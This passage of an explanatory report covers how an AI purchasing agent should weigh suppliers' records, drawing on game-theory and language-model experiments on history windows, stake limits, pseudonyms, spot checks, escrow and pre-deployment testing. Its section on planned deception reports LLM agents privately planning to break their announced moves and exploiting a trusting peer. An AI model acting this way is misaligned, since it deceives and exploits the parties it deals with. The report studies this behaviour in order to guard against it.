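The seven models are also well behind current ones, and no one seems to have tested the full range of windows on newer models. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) does show that models can still cooperate in a short game when they see the complete record. Four small open models, each with a full log of the game and its conversation, played 15 rounds against GPT-4.1 mini, and both sides cooperated in about 74 percent of rounds. But 15 rounds is a short history, and the study didn't compare the full log with smaller windows.

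### How people respond to a limited record

People also cooperate most when they see a little history. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, had 368 students play 150 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in groups of eight. Partners were anonymous and changed at random after each round, so students couldn't rely on their own memories. The screen showed what had happened in their most recent meetings with the current partner, from zero to four meetings depending on the session.

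Cooperation began at about 50 percent in every session. It fell to about 10 percent among students who saw no history and ended above 50 percent in all the other sessions. It peaked at about 60 percent when students could see two past meetings, which was significantly higher than with none or four, though the drop from two to four was modest.

Ma and colleagues explain the peak by two opposing effects. A longer clean record makes people less tempted to cheat a good partner. But people also react more strongly to a partner's defections than to cooperation, and a longer record gives those defections more influence. In their model, a student who sees n cooperative moves in the last L meetings cooperates with probability

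(n/L)^(0.097L) × (1 − 0.3^L).

If the partner has always cooperated, showing four past meetings instead of two raises this from 91 to 99 percent. If the partner cooperated half the time, it falls from 80 to 76 percent. A longer history therefore helps partners with a spotless record and harms those with a mixed one. Every honest supplier will eventually have a mixed record. Students also returned to cooperation sooner after a record of nothing but defection if they saw only one past meeting.

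Liu and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that a long history overwhelms people. Four past moves can hardly overwhelm a university student, so it is more likely that people give bad news more weight than good. The curves for people and models have a similar shape, but the human curve stops at four rounds, so it doesn't show what happens at 80.

Forgetting isn't always helpful in theory either. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* models players who base each move only on the previous round but use their memory of past payoffs to decide which strategies to copy. Populations with perfect payoff memory cooperated systematically more than those with limited payoff memory. A buyer could similarly use a short record to make its next decision and a complete one to review whether its policy works.

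### How the wording of the record affects the agent

Even when the record is short, a model can fail to resume cooperating after its counterpart defects. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a program that defected in the first round and then always cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated again. The result held when the researchers changed the order and labels of the options or replaced points with dollars. *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023) found that GPT-4 instructed to be fair cooperated only about 2 percent of the time after its opponent had defected.

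GPT-4's continued defection may not have been retaliation. The game had a known length of ten rounds, and constant defection earns the most against a partner that cooperates whatever happens. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that the opponent would defect once and then cooperate, it defected throughout. When they instead added a sentence saying that the other player could sometimes make mistakes, GPT-4 returned to cooperation in round 3 after the same defection.

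*Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that other models of that period, namely Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, cooperated more than people usually do. GPT-4's harshness is weak evidence about how current models behave. A buyer should tell its agent how often honest suppliers fail. If the prompt gives the true figure, such as one order in ten, the model can judge a missed delivery against a realistic standard. If the prompt exaggerates the figure, the agent will mistake theft for honest failure.

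*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied how the format of the record affects more recent models. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played ten-round games against a copy of itself. The history appeared either as a table or as sentences, with or without running statistics such as each side's cooperation rate. Each version ran 30 times.

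Format significantly affected cooperation only for GPT-5.2, which cooperated 6.2 percentage points less with sentences than with a table. Adding statistics to the sentences recovered 1.8 of those points. Gemini's cooperation varied by up to 13.8 points between formats, but its games differed so much from one another that this could have been chance.

Games between copies of a model may not be the best way to detect the effects of how history is presented. When Claude Haiku played another Claude Haiku, adding statistics to the sentences changed its cooperation by about 2 points. Against four fixed strategies, including constant cooperation and constant defection, the average change was 11 points. A format that has little effect between copies could matter more with a supplier that behaves differently.

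The format of the instructions affected cooperation much more than the format of the history. Ye and colleagues told the models to maximise their long-term payoff, look for exploitable patterns and adjust their strategy to gain an advantage. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2 percent of the time when these instructions were in ordinary sentences, about 97 percent when they were in a table, and 23.0 percent when nearly the same words were in a bulleted list. Claude Haiku's cooperation also fell by 77.7 percentage points when the sentences became a bulleted list. A company that carefully designs its order history could therefore lose the benefit by reformatting the instructions above it.

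### What to show the purchasing agent

The purchasing agent's prompt should describe the last two or three orders in detail. The experiments give no reason to include 80, and even five may be too many for some models. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation fell from 92.1 percent when it saw two past rounds to 36.2 percent when it saw five. But a history of only two orders can also mislead, because the same broken lorry might have caused both to fail.

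Running counts can make up for the older orders that a short window leaves out. Beside the recent orders, the prompt can state that the supplier has delivered eight of nine orders, that the trust estimate is 0.82 and that paying in advance requires 0.67. Code should calculate these figures from every genuine order, with whatever forgetting factor the designer has chosen. The eight deliveries then still count without taking up eight lines, and a supplier that never delivers can't regain the agent's trust merely because its failures have left the window. Liu and colleagues didn't test a short window together with counts, so the case for combining them rests on the weaknesses of each alone, not on direct evidence that the combination works.

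For each failure, the summary should record the cause and any repair. "Order 9: not delivered" gives the model little to reason with. A better entry is "Order 9: not delivered. Supplier reported a breakdown. Repair invoice checked with the garage. 10 units refunded." If the invoice turned out to be forged, the entry should record that just as plainly. It should also include what the buyer did beforehand, such as paying late.

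An entry like this can make an agent more forgiving without falsifying anything. The failure stays in the record and the counts, but the entry also shows that somebody investigated it and the supplier covered the loss. Deleting the entry after the refund would falsify the record, though on a smaller scale than the invented history, and a supplier that repeatedly failed and paid only when caught would appear to have no failures.

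Summaries should label the supplier's own statements as such. When a language model writes the summaries, "supplier reported a breakdown" can easily become "lorry broke down", which implies that someone checked. The software should also build each summary from the original records instead of revising the previous summary. Otherwise, an error made in March will still be in the December summary, with nothing in the text to contradict it.

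The complete log can stay outside the prompt. It should record every order, message, payment and refusal, along with the exact text the model saw when it made each decision. Code can search the log for patterns that neither a short window nor a total would reveal, such as a supplier that delivers every small order but fails on most large ones, and add a line to the prompt when it finds one. If a supplier complains of unfair treatment, staff can compare the summary the model saw with the records and check whether the agent was responding to the supplier's conduct or to a poor description of it.

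## Limiting losses to counterparts that earn trust to exploit it

A purchasing agent can keep complete records, summarise them fairly and still draw the wrong conclusion, because the supplier's own choices produce the record. A dishonest supplier can make eight deliveries just to win a larger order that it doesn't intend to fill. It gains even while building this record, because it keeps 15 units on every honest order in the 10-unit game.

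### When a better record means more temptation

*Tempting the Agent* models a seller whose reputation brings in business. A better reputation gives the seller more future income to lose by cheating, but it also leads customers to entrust more money to the seller, so there is more to steal. The paper proves that under some conditions the second effect is larger, so the temptation to cheat grows as the reputation improves. The result is theoretical, with no data on real sellers, but it means an agent shouldn't raise its stakes indefinitely as a counterpart's record gets longer.

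A counterpart can also alternate between good and bad conduct. As shown earlier, a supplier facing a plain count and a threshold of 0.67 can keep nearly one payment in three without delivering. A forgetting factor of 0.9 only reduces this to one in four. Just after each theft, the agent's estimate is 0.674, still above the threshold, so it orders again. The supplier averages 18.75 units a round instead of 15, and the buyer averages 11.25.

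The pattern is profitable only because the agent keeps ordering after each theft. If the agent skipped its next two orders after each unexplained failure, as described earlier, the pattern would be unprofitable as long as the relationship was likely to continue.

### How large a stake a relationship can protect

Refusing later orders deters a supplier only if those orders are worth more to it than what it can steal now. Suppose a supplier normally receives 10 units a round, which become 30, and keeps 15. The buyer then sends it 100 units in one round, which become 300, and the supplier should return 150. If it keeps all 300, it gains an extra 150 but ends the relationship and loses the 15 it would earn in each later round.

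Cheating therefore gains it 150 units immediately. If each round has a probability δ of being followed by another, the counterpart can expect δ/(1 − δ) further rounds, and honesty pays only when

15 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 150.

This requires δ to be at least 10/11, or about 0.91, so the counterpart must expect at least ten more ordinary rounds. For an ordinary 10-unit order, expecting one more round was enough.

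The trust estimate of 0.82 does not account for this, because it is based on orders where the supplier could have gained only 15 by cheating.

The same reasoning gives a limit for any order. If the agent stakes x, the counterpart owes it 1.5x and gains that amount by keeping everything. Let V be what the counterpart expects to earn from the rest of the relationship. Honesty pays only if 1.5x is no more than V, so the agent should never let a counterpart owe it more than the future relationship is worth to that counterpart. With ordinary rounds worth 15 to the counterpart, the limits are:

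| Chance of each further round | Expected further rounds | Value of the future to the counterpart | Highest safe stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 135 | 90 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 285 | 190 |

These figures assume that the counterpart would earn nothing if it lost this buyer. If it could find another customer worth 12 units a round, it would lose only 3 a round by cheating, and at δ = 0.9 the highest safe stake would be 18 instead of 90. A supplier close to bankruptcy may also have less to lose, because it may not expect many further rounds with anyone. The buyer can only estimate V, and it should estimate low. This limit applies in addition to the reserve and the Kelly share, so the agent should stake the smallest of the three amounts.

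A large order is dangerous when it is large compared with the orders that follow. If the buyer staked 100 every round, the supplier would have 150 a round to lose, and δ = 1/2 would again be enough. A buyer that needs just one order of 100 can split it into ten instalments of 10 and pay for each after the previous one arrives. This takes longer, but the supplier never holds more than 10 units. The buyer should also avoid paying in advance for its last order before changing suppliers, particularly if the supplier knows it is the last.

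### Why cheap names make newcomers suspect

The limit also assumes that a counterpart that cheats loses the relationship permanently. If it can return under a new name and get normal orders again after three rounds with none, it loses only about 37 units at δ = 0.9, instead of 135. The highest safe stake then falls from 90 to 24.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) analyzed how free name changes affect a whole population. Their players meet at random to play the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and its partner loses 1. Everyone can look up the full history of any name. In each round, new players replace a share α of the existing ones.

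If names are permanent, players can defect against anyone who broke the rules in the previous round, and nearly everyone cooperates. If players can change names freely, a player can defect and return as a newcomer whom everybody treats well. Cooperation then survives only if newcomers "pay their dues". In Friedman and Resnick's solution, newcomers cooperate with established players, who sometimes defect against them. If a tenth of the players leave each round, established players must defect in about 58 percent of these meetings. A player that cheats and changes its name faces these defections again, which cancels the gain from cheating.

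The average payoff per round is 1 − α/(2 − α), which is about 0.95 for α = 0.1, compared with 1 if names are permanent. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does significantly better in a large population whose members occasionally make mistakes. The players could trust newcomers and punish everyone after any defection, but with enough players, somebody makes a mistake in almost every round, so the punishment never ends.

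Traders therefore have to distrust newcomers when new names are free. Honest newcomers suffer for something they haven't done, because any treatment that spared them would also spare returning cheats. A buyer on an open marketplace shouldn't give a new supplier the 85 percent base rate of its established suppliers. Only cheats have a reason to change their names, so newcomers will include a higher proportion of cheats than the market as a whole. The base rate should come from the first orders of earlier newcomers.

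As examples of dues, Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear, and card collectors who expect the trader without a reputation to post their card first. In their model, having newcomers give something to established players is more efficient than having everyone start with low stakes, because small trades forgo some of the gains from cooperation. A buyer therefore has reason to ask a new supplier for a discount, or for delivery before payment, and not just to keep its first order small. To deter a supplier that could gain 15 units by cheating, the dues would have to be worth about 17 units at δ = 0.9, slightly more than its profit on one order. Much higher dues would drive honest firms away for no benefit.

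A marketplace could instead charge an entry fee for each new name, but a single fee rarely works for everyone. In Friedman and Resnick's example, rich players care about money only a hundredth as much as poor ones. With α = 0.1, the fee would have to exceed about 111 points to stop rich players from cheating and re-entering, but a poor player expects to gain only about 10 points during its whole time in the game.

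Their preferred remedy is an identifier that each person can obtain only once in a given market. An intermediary checks who the applicant is and signs the new identifier without seeing it, using a cryptographic method that works like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Other players then know that the holder has no second identifier, but nobody learns who the holder is. This restores nearly full cooperation in the model.

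Companies can undermine such a scheme more easily than individuals, because one owner can register several firms, each running many agents. *Tempting the Agent* describes ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain. The standard gives each agent a lasting entry where customers can leave feedback, but it doesn't tie that entry to a person or company that a cheated customer could hold responsible. The purchasing agent should therefore file its records under the supplier's legal owner and treat an agent without a known owner as a newcomer, however good its ratings.

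### The same name with a different model

An AI counterpart can also change while its name stays the same. A supplier can replace the language model behind its sales agent overnight, or rewrite the agent's prompt, and the buyer will see the same name and the same record of eight deliveries.

In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested how an agent behaves when its operator changes the model but keeps everything else. They gave GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash the same description of a rule-abiding office assistant and the same memories of three occasions when it had resisted pressure to cut corners. In each of 5,760 runs, they asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between rules and pressure, had it decide a case of that kind, and then challenged its answer.

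All three models promised to comply with the rules, but their decisions under pressure differed, so a buyer can't detect a change by asking the supplier's agent whether it still follows the same policy. Only some swaps changed the agent's behaviour significantly. The description and memories made one model much more compliant and had a negligible effect on the other two. The three models came from different developers, so an upgrade from one version of a model to the next might matter less.

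An agent can also lose its instructions by accident. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reports that agents that had lost their system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) went back to the model's default identity on the second turn, even with 15 turns of earlier conversation in view. Their replies could still look appropriate, so the loss was easy to miss.

A buyer can require suppliers to report any change to their agent's model or instructions as a condition of paying in advance. After a change, the company that owns the agent still has the same debts and legal duties, so its history of honouring prepaid orders remains good evidence. But the agent's habits in negotiation, such as whether it keeps to an agreed price, may be entirely new. The purchasing agent could trust the company as much as before but return to small stakes on anything the supplier's agent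 decides by itself, until several orders have gone well. Unreported changes are harder to deal with, and they are another reason to keep stakes below the limit even with an old partner.

### Planned deception in repeated games

Experiments on language models give some idea of how often agents plan to mislead one another. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced its intended move, and then chose its actual move. It then saw what everyone had done and gave each of the others a trust score from 1 to 5, which it could consult when planning the next round. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6. They tested 18 combinations of model and game in which all five agents ran the same model, and 108 conditions in which the group mixed models, with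 20 trials of each.

How often an agent broke its word depended heavily on the game. In the diner's dilemma, five people split a bill equally, so each person gains by ordering the expensive meal, but all would be better off if everyone ordered the cheap one. GPT-5.2 acted against 96.7 percent of its announcements in this game, but only 15.3 percent in a game where the group's reward depended on its least hard-working member. Claude's rate ranged from zero to 61.9 percent and Llama's from 10.2 to 98.6 percent. A supplier's agent that has been truthful about delivery dates may therefore be much less truthful about prices.

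Most of these broken announcements were planned. In the conditions with the most deception, the private plan already contained the later move in over 90 percent of cases. The one clear exception was a game in which one player had to make a sacrifice or everyone lost, where only 4.5 percent of GPT-5.2's broken announcements were planned. The models wrote these plans on request, so the plans may not show what produced the decision. The prompt also asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

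A broken announcement doesn't always harm anyone. When Llama played the diner's dilemma with copies of itself, it broke 98.4 percent of its announcements, but usually by announcing the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one. The five copies averaged 2.99 points each, almost the maximum of 3 for a group that cooperates. Copies of GPT-5.2 ordered the expensive meal and got 2 points each.

Llama scored poorly when grouped with other models. As the only Llama agent in a group with four GPT-5.2 agents, it averaged 0.82 points a round while they averaged 2.37. With four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 while they averaged 2.62. Llama tended to rely on the others' announcements and order the cheap meal, while they ordered the expensive one. When Llama announced after everyone else, its average fell to 0.23 with GPT-5.2 and −0.10 with Claude. The gap opened in the first round and lasted all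 ten, even though Llama had access to the results and its own trust scores. The gap was much smaller in the other games, at most 0.45 points.

The experiment shows lasting exploitation but not the slow build-up of trust described above, because the majority took advantage of Llama from the start. Llama had a history available but didn't use it enough. A simple rule, such as ordering the expensive meal after two broken announcements, would have prevented most of the losses.

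The trust scores could also be misleading. When GPT-5.2 and Claude played together, both began by announcing the cheap meal and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round they were announcing the expensive meal truthfully, and their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to about 4, but their payoffs stayed at 2 points each. The scores measured whether the other agent did what it had announced, not whether it would cooperate. For example, a supplier that openly refuses refunds is truthful, but that isn't a reason to pay it in advance.

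### Checking some of the time

An agent that can't be sure of a counterpart can check its work, but checking takes time and money. A missing delivery is obvious, while detecting that a batch of parts was made from cheaper steel may take a laboratory test. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) defines an agent as trusting a counterpart when it stops checking every action and checks only occasionally.

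One model of this problem uses a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a player that cooperates loses 1 point and its partner gains 2. A tit-for-tat player gives up 0.25 points every round to find out what its partner did. A trusting player does the same until its partner has cooperated three more times than it has defected. After that, it checks with a probability of one in four each round and otherwise cooperates without checking. If it finds a defection, it returns to tit-for-tat permanently. An exploiter cooperates until it has earned this trust, then always defects.

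Under these figures, the trusting player earns about 46 points over 50 rounds with an honest partner, and the tit-for-tat player earns 37.5. An exploiter cheats the trusting player four times on average before it notices, but cheats the tit-for-tat player only once. Occasional checking is therefore better when most partners are honest and the relationship is long. In Han and colleagues' evolutionary simulations, where players copy those who earn more, the trusting strategy was the most common when each check deducted up to about 0.3 points. Tit-for-tat did as well when checks deducted nothing, and players who always defected took over when the deduction was very large.

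Higher stakes also helped the exploiter. In games of about 20 rounds, it became the most common type once the payoffs were a thousand times larger, because one betrayal then gained it more than it could lose in the remaining rounds. Longer games protected the trusting players over a wider range of stakes. These results agree with the limit on stakes derived above.

The right frequency of checks depends on what the counterpart could gain. Suppose a supplier can save g units on each order by using cheaper steel, and the buyer ends the relationship if a test reveals it. If the buyer tests each order with probability p, cheating is unprofitable when

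p ≥ g/V,

where V is again the value of the future relationship to the supplier. If the supplier saves 3 units and V is 135, testing one order in 45 is enough. If it saves 30, the buyer needs to test more than one in five. The rate should therefore rise for large orders and towards the end of a contract.

The checks also need to be unpredictable. If the buyer tests every fourth delivery, a supplier that works out the pattern can use good steel for that delivery and cheap steel for the rest. If ordinary code picks the tests at random, every bad delivery is equally likely to be tested. The buyer should announce that it tests, because secret tests don't deter cheating, but it should not reveal which deliveries it will test or how long a good record must be to earn lighter checking. Han and colleagues model an exploiter that knows exactly when its partner begins to trust it. They describe this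 as the worst case and advise players to keep that point hidden.

*The evolution of trust as a cognitive shortcut in repeated interactions* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) models players who sometimes defect by mistake. Occasional checking then has a second advantage, because a trusting player doesn't see mistakes in the rounds it doesn't check and so starts fewer cycles of retaliation than a tit-for-tat player. In the prisoner's dilemma, adding the trust-based strategies raised cooperation most when 2 to 3 percent of moves went wrong. But reducing the checks from one round in four to one in 25 lowered cooperation in that game, while raising it in two others where players had less to gain by exploiting a cooperator.

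Both models assume that a check always reveals the truth and that a player never trusts again after catching a defection. Perret and colleagues point out that restoring trust might help honest partners who made a mistake, but would also give exploiters another chance. Since one bad batch may be an accident, a buyer that tests one delivery in 20 and finds a bad batch could test the next ten before deciding whether to trust the supplier.

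### Contracts, mediators and escrow

Even with limits and checks, the agent still relies on the counterpart wanting future business. Other arrangements can make cooperation worthwhile without a shared past. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four approaches using six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models were told to maximise their own points, and they played the prisoner's dilemma, the traveller's dilemma, a public goods game and a trust game in every possible pairing or group.

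Under repetition, the same players had a 0.8 probability of meeting again after each round and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, partners changed every round, but each player saw its new partner's recent history. A richer version added the histories of that partner's earlier partners, and of those partners' partners. Under mediation, players could let a third party choose their moves according to a published plan, such as cooperating only if everyone had delegated. Under contracts, players agreed on payments that depended on what each of them did. For mediation and contracts, every model proposed an arrangement and the players voted.

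In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which the more successful models became more common. This simulation wasn't possible for reputation.

| Arrangement | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, richer history | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, basic history | 0.32 | – |
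| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

These models therefore benefited much more from direct experience of a partner than from a report about a stranger, and more still from binding arrangements. Selection raised cooperation because it removed weaker models such as GPT-4o, which often failed to delegate to a mediator even when that was in its interest. The group usually needed only one good proposal, and in most settings at least one won every player's approval 70 to 90 percent of the time.

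The richer history can show why a player defected. If a player defects against a known cheat, a basic history shows the defection but not the cheat's earlier conduct that justified it. The richer history shows both, so others can avoid punishing a player who was enforcing the rules. The models didn't use it this way. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history, so they gave no reward for a good record that extra detail could have made more accurate. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the additional information, or how they worded it, did more harm than good. Shorter histories also tended to work better under reputation. But the difference between 0.32 and 0.23 is small compared with the uncertainty in both figures, so it is safer to conclude only that more detail didn't help.

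Contracts and mediators had an advantage in the experiment that they lack in trade, because software carried out every payment and plan exactly. A real buyer may have to sue, and suing over 10 units isn't worth it. Escrow avoids this problem because a third party holds the payment until the goods arrive. Suppose an escrow service charges the buyer 1 unit in the 10-unit game and refunds the stake if nothing arrives. The buyer then ends up with 14 units after a delivery and 9 after a failure, so the trust threshold falls from 0.67 to (10 − 9)/(14 − 9), or 0.20.

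The record still determines when escrow is worth its fee. Paying directly returns more on average only if the trust estimate is above 0.90. After the ninth delivery goes missing, the estimate is 0.82, and escrow returns 13.1 units on average, compared with 12.3 for paying directly and 10 for refusing. The purchasing agent should therefore use escrow for the tenth order and return to paying directly once the supplier's record raises the estimate above 0.90.

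Escrow doesn't help a supplier that needs the advance to buy steel. The supplier could instead post a bond, which it forfeits if it cheats. With the stake of 100 and a 0.8 chance of each further round, the supplier gains 150 by cheating and loses future business worth 60, so the bond must be at least 90. But a supplier short of cash is unlikely to have 90 to spare. *Tempting the Agent* adds that tying up money makes honest work less profitable, so a larger bond isn't always better.

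A verified identity makes the threat of lost business credible and gives the buyer someone to sue, so it matters most for large orders and long contracts. It doesn't protect any particular payment. Escrow and bonds can work even with an anonymous counterpart, but someone has to decide whether the goods were satisfactory. ERC-8183, another proposed Ethereum standard, assigns this decision to an evaluator, who releases or refunds the money. Before relying on an evaluator, the buyer should find out who pays it and whether the supplier could be running it.

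## Measuring an agent's trust behaviour before deployment

The purchasing agent now has a trust threshold, a forgetting factor, a limit on its stakes and a rule for responding to failures, but its language model may not follow any of them. The manufacturer should test the whole system before the agent spends real money. The model's answer when asked how far it trusts a given supplier is a poor guide to what the agent will do, although asking would be the quickest test.

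### Stated trust and costly choices

In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) tried several ways of making one copy of a model trust another, such as three turns of small talk or an instruction describing a long collaboration. They then measured trust with an 18-question scale that psychologists use for close relationships and 36 investment games with budgets of up to $100,000. They also tested whether the model changed its answer to a contentious question after reading a fixed counter-argument from the other copy.

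Methods that raised one measure of trust tended to barely change the others or to lower them. Small talk made GPT-4o report much more trust in its partner but hardly changed how much it invested. After the trust-building, DeepSeek-V3 became easier to persuade but invested less when budgets were large. A supplier's agent that chats pleasantly might therefore get a buyer's agent to accept a claim it would otherwise reject, even if the buyer's agent's stated trust doesn't change.

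None of these methods gave the model evidence of its partner's behaviour, so the experiment can't show whether the trust a model reports follows its partner's actual record. Reported trust sometimes does follow that record. When copies of Claude played a public goods game in Shi and colleagues' experiment, their average trust score rose from 1.00 to 4.19 out of 5 as the share of broken announcements fell from at least 97 percent to 8 percent. But as the diner's dilemma showed, such scores can reflect whether partners tell the truth without reflecting whether they cooperate.

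A model can also say it trusts one counterpart more and then bet on the other. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) asked eight models from 2024 to rate their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm on 27 tasks. All eight rated the human higher, by 5 to 31 points out of 100 on average. The models then saw ten past predictions from each, with the results, and had to bet $100 on either the human or the algorithm. One had been right 90 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. Most of the models bet on the algorithm too often, including when it was the worse predictor.

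Bo and colleagues repeated the tests in January 2026 with newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. The gap in ratings had almost closed, the bets were mostly right, and the small remaining inconsistency was in the opposite direction. Current models may be even more consistent, but the result reversed in 18 months, which is a reason to rerun the test after every upgrade.

A model's predictions of its own conduct are not a reliable substitute for testing it. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models that played the sender in a trust game while acting as invented people. Each model predicted how much it would send to a partner with a known, fixed rule for returning money. The predictions mostly got worse the further ahead the models had to predict, up to six rounds. Those models are small and old, and they were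 imitating people, so the finding may not apply to a purchasing agent.

A model can identify the right move and still not make it. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, most models that saw a history of their peers' answers picked out the most reliable peer more than 90 percent of the time on one set of exam questions. Acting on that information is a separate skill. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each and let them pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ended below 120, there was a probability p that all players would lose their remaining money. The group does best by paying nothing when p is below one-half and exactly 120 when it is above.

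When Huynh and colleagues asked which plan paid more at a given risk, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 usually answered correctly, but in the game each paid about 20 units whether p was 0.1 or 0.9. A strong dislike of risk could explain that, but not why Haiku and Flash-Lite also paid about 20 when p was zero and there was nothing to protect. When the researchers used neutral wording and said that only the player's own cash mattered, these payments at zero risk fell to 0.3 and 1.4 units. A company should therefore test its agent with the exact prompt the agent will use in service.

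Choices that put something at risk are better evidence, because the company will have to bear their consequences. They still need a baseline, because a model may send money for reasons other than trust, as GPT-4 did in the trust game.

### Paying to check a teammate

Chen measures trust by how often an agent pays to check a teammate's work. Four agents play a series of escape games. Each has its own arithmetic puzzle, and the four answers make up a password. Agents can't see one another's answers, only who has endorsed an answer to each puzzle. In each round, an agent can pass, spend one coin to see another puzzle and solve it, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees every surviving agent, but a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, one agent is eliminated at random. Agents start with four coins and score whatever they have left if they escape, or zero if they die.

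Three of the agents are copies of the model under test. The fourth follows a script that determines which games it answers wrongly. The others aren't told about these errors, but they can infer them when an agent solves the fourth puzzle and gets a different result, or when a volunteer dies.

Some models check a great deal whoever they are playing with. To allow for this, Chen also ran a memoryless copy of each model, which had the same prompt but carried nothing over from one game to the next. The difference between the two versions shows how much the teammates' record changed the agent's behaviour. The table gives the number of checks per game by the three copies together, leaving out games in which the scripted partner was wrong:

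| Model | Memoryless copy | Partner always right | Change | Partner wrong in game 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 |

Four of the six models cut their checks by roughly 60 to 85 percent when the partner was reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed, and Chen's paper is inconsistent about whether the smaller drop for GPT-5.4-mini is statistically significant. An Opus agent explained that earlier games had "established a perfectly reliable coordination pattern". This explanation refers to the whole team, and the drop in checks also reflects the whole team's history, because the other copies had also built up a record.

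### Suspicion after a failure

When the partner gave a wrong answer in the first game, the agents had no reason yet to trust it. Over the next ten games, in which the partner was reliable, Opus and GPT-5.1 checked more than they did with a partner that had never failed, but less than their memoryless copies. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked about as often as its memoryless copy. Sonnet made 2.19 checks per game after the failure and 2.20 without one, so Chen's description of an early failure as keeping checks well above the trusting level doesn't apply to it.

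Sonnet and Opus could also lose trust in a partner after forming it. When the partner was right for three games and then wrong for two, Sonnet's average rose to 2.87 checks and Opus's to 2.51.

The models differed in whom they checked. After one early failure, GPT-5.1 directed 48 percent of its checks at the scripted partner, compared with 7 percent for its memoryless copy. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from 3 to 28 percent. For the two Claude models, it stayed at about a quarter, the share expected from checking all four puzzles equally. Chen concludes that GPT-5.1 and Gemini Pro single out the partner that failed, while the Claude models check the whole team again.

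A share doesn't show how many extra checks fall on innocent teammates, but multiplying the shares by the totals gives a rough count. Compared with games in which the partner never failed, Gemini Pro made about 1.4 more checks per game on teammates other than the culprit, Opus 0.4, GPT-5.1 0.3 and Sonnet none. Gemini Pro had the largest increase by this count, although Chen classes it as targeting the culprit. Some of these checks were reasonable, because a volunteer's death proves that an answer was wrong but not who gave it. A buyer, however, usually knows which supplier failed to deliver, and so has less reason to doubt the others.

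The timing of a partner's failures mattered too. Chen compared a partner that was wrong in games 1 and 2 with one that was wrong in games 1 and 5. Opus aimed 53 percent of its checks at the partner with adjacent failures and 37 percent at the one with separate failures. For Sonnet, the figures were 57 and 24 percent. Clustered failures thus drew a larger share of the Claude models' checks, but the total number of checks was almost the same in both cases.

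The timing of the cluster complicates this result. When the two adjacent failures came in games 4 and 5, Opus aimed only 27 percent of its checks at the partner, fewer than after two separate failures. That average includes three games before any failure, but even in the last three games the share was 39 percent, compared with 55 percent when the cluster came at the start. GPT-5.1 and Gemini Pro, by contrast, ended up more suspicious of a partner that had broken a good record than of one that had started badly.

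A buyer may be wrong to be extra suspicious when a supplier's failures come in a cluster, because they may share one cause, such as a broken lorry. But the cluster could also mean that the supplier has changed hands, so the agent should find out the cause before it reacts.

Trust recovered more slowly than it had first grown. The extra checking declined over the 11 games, but most models still checked more than they did with a partner that had never failed. Slow recovery may be reasonable. Under the plain count described earlier, a new supplier reaches an estimate of 0.86 after five successful deliveries, but one that fails its first order needs 11 successful deliveries after that to reach the same figure. A designer should compare the agent's recovery with what its own estimate implies, rather than expect trust to return at once.

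### Why the most suspicious model scored worst

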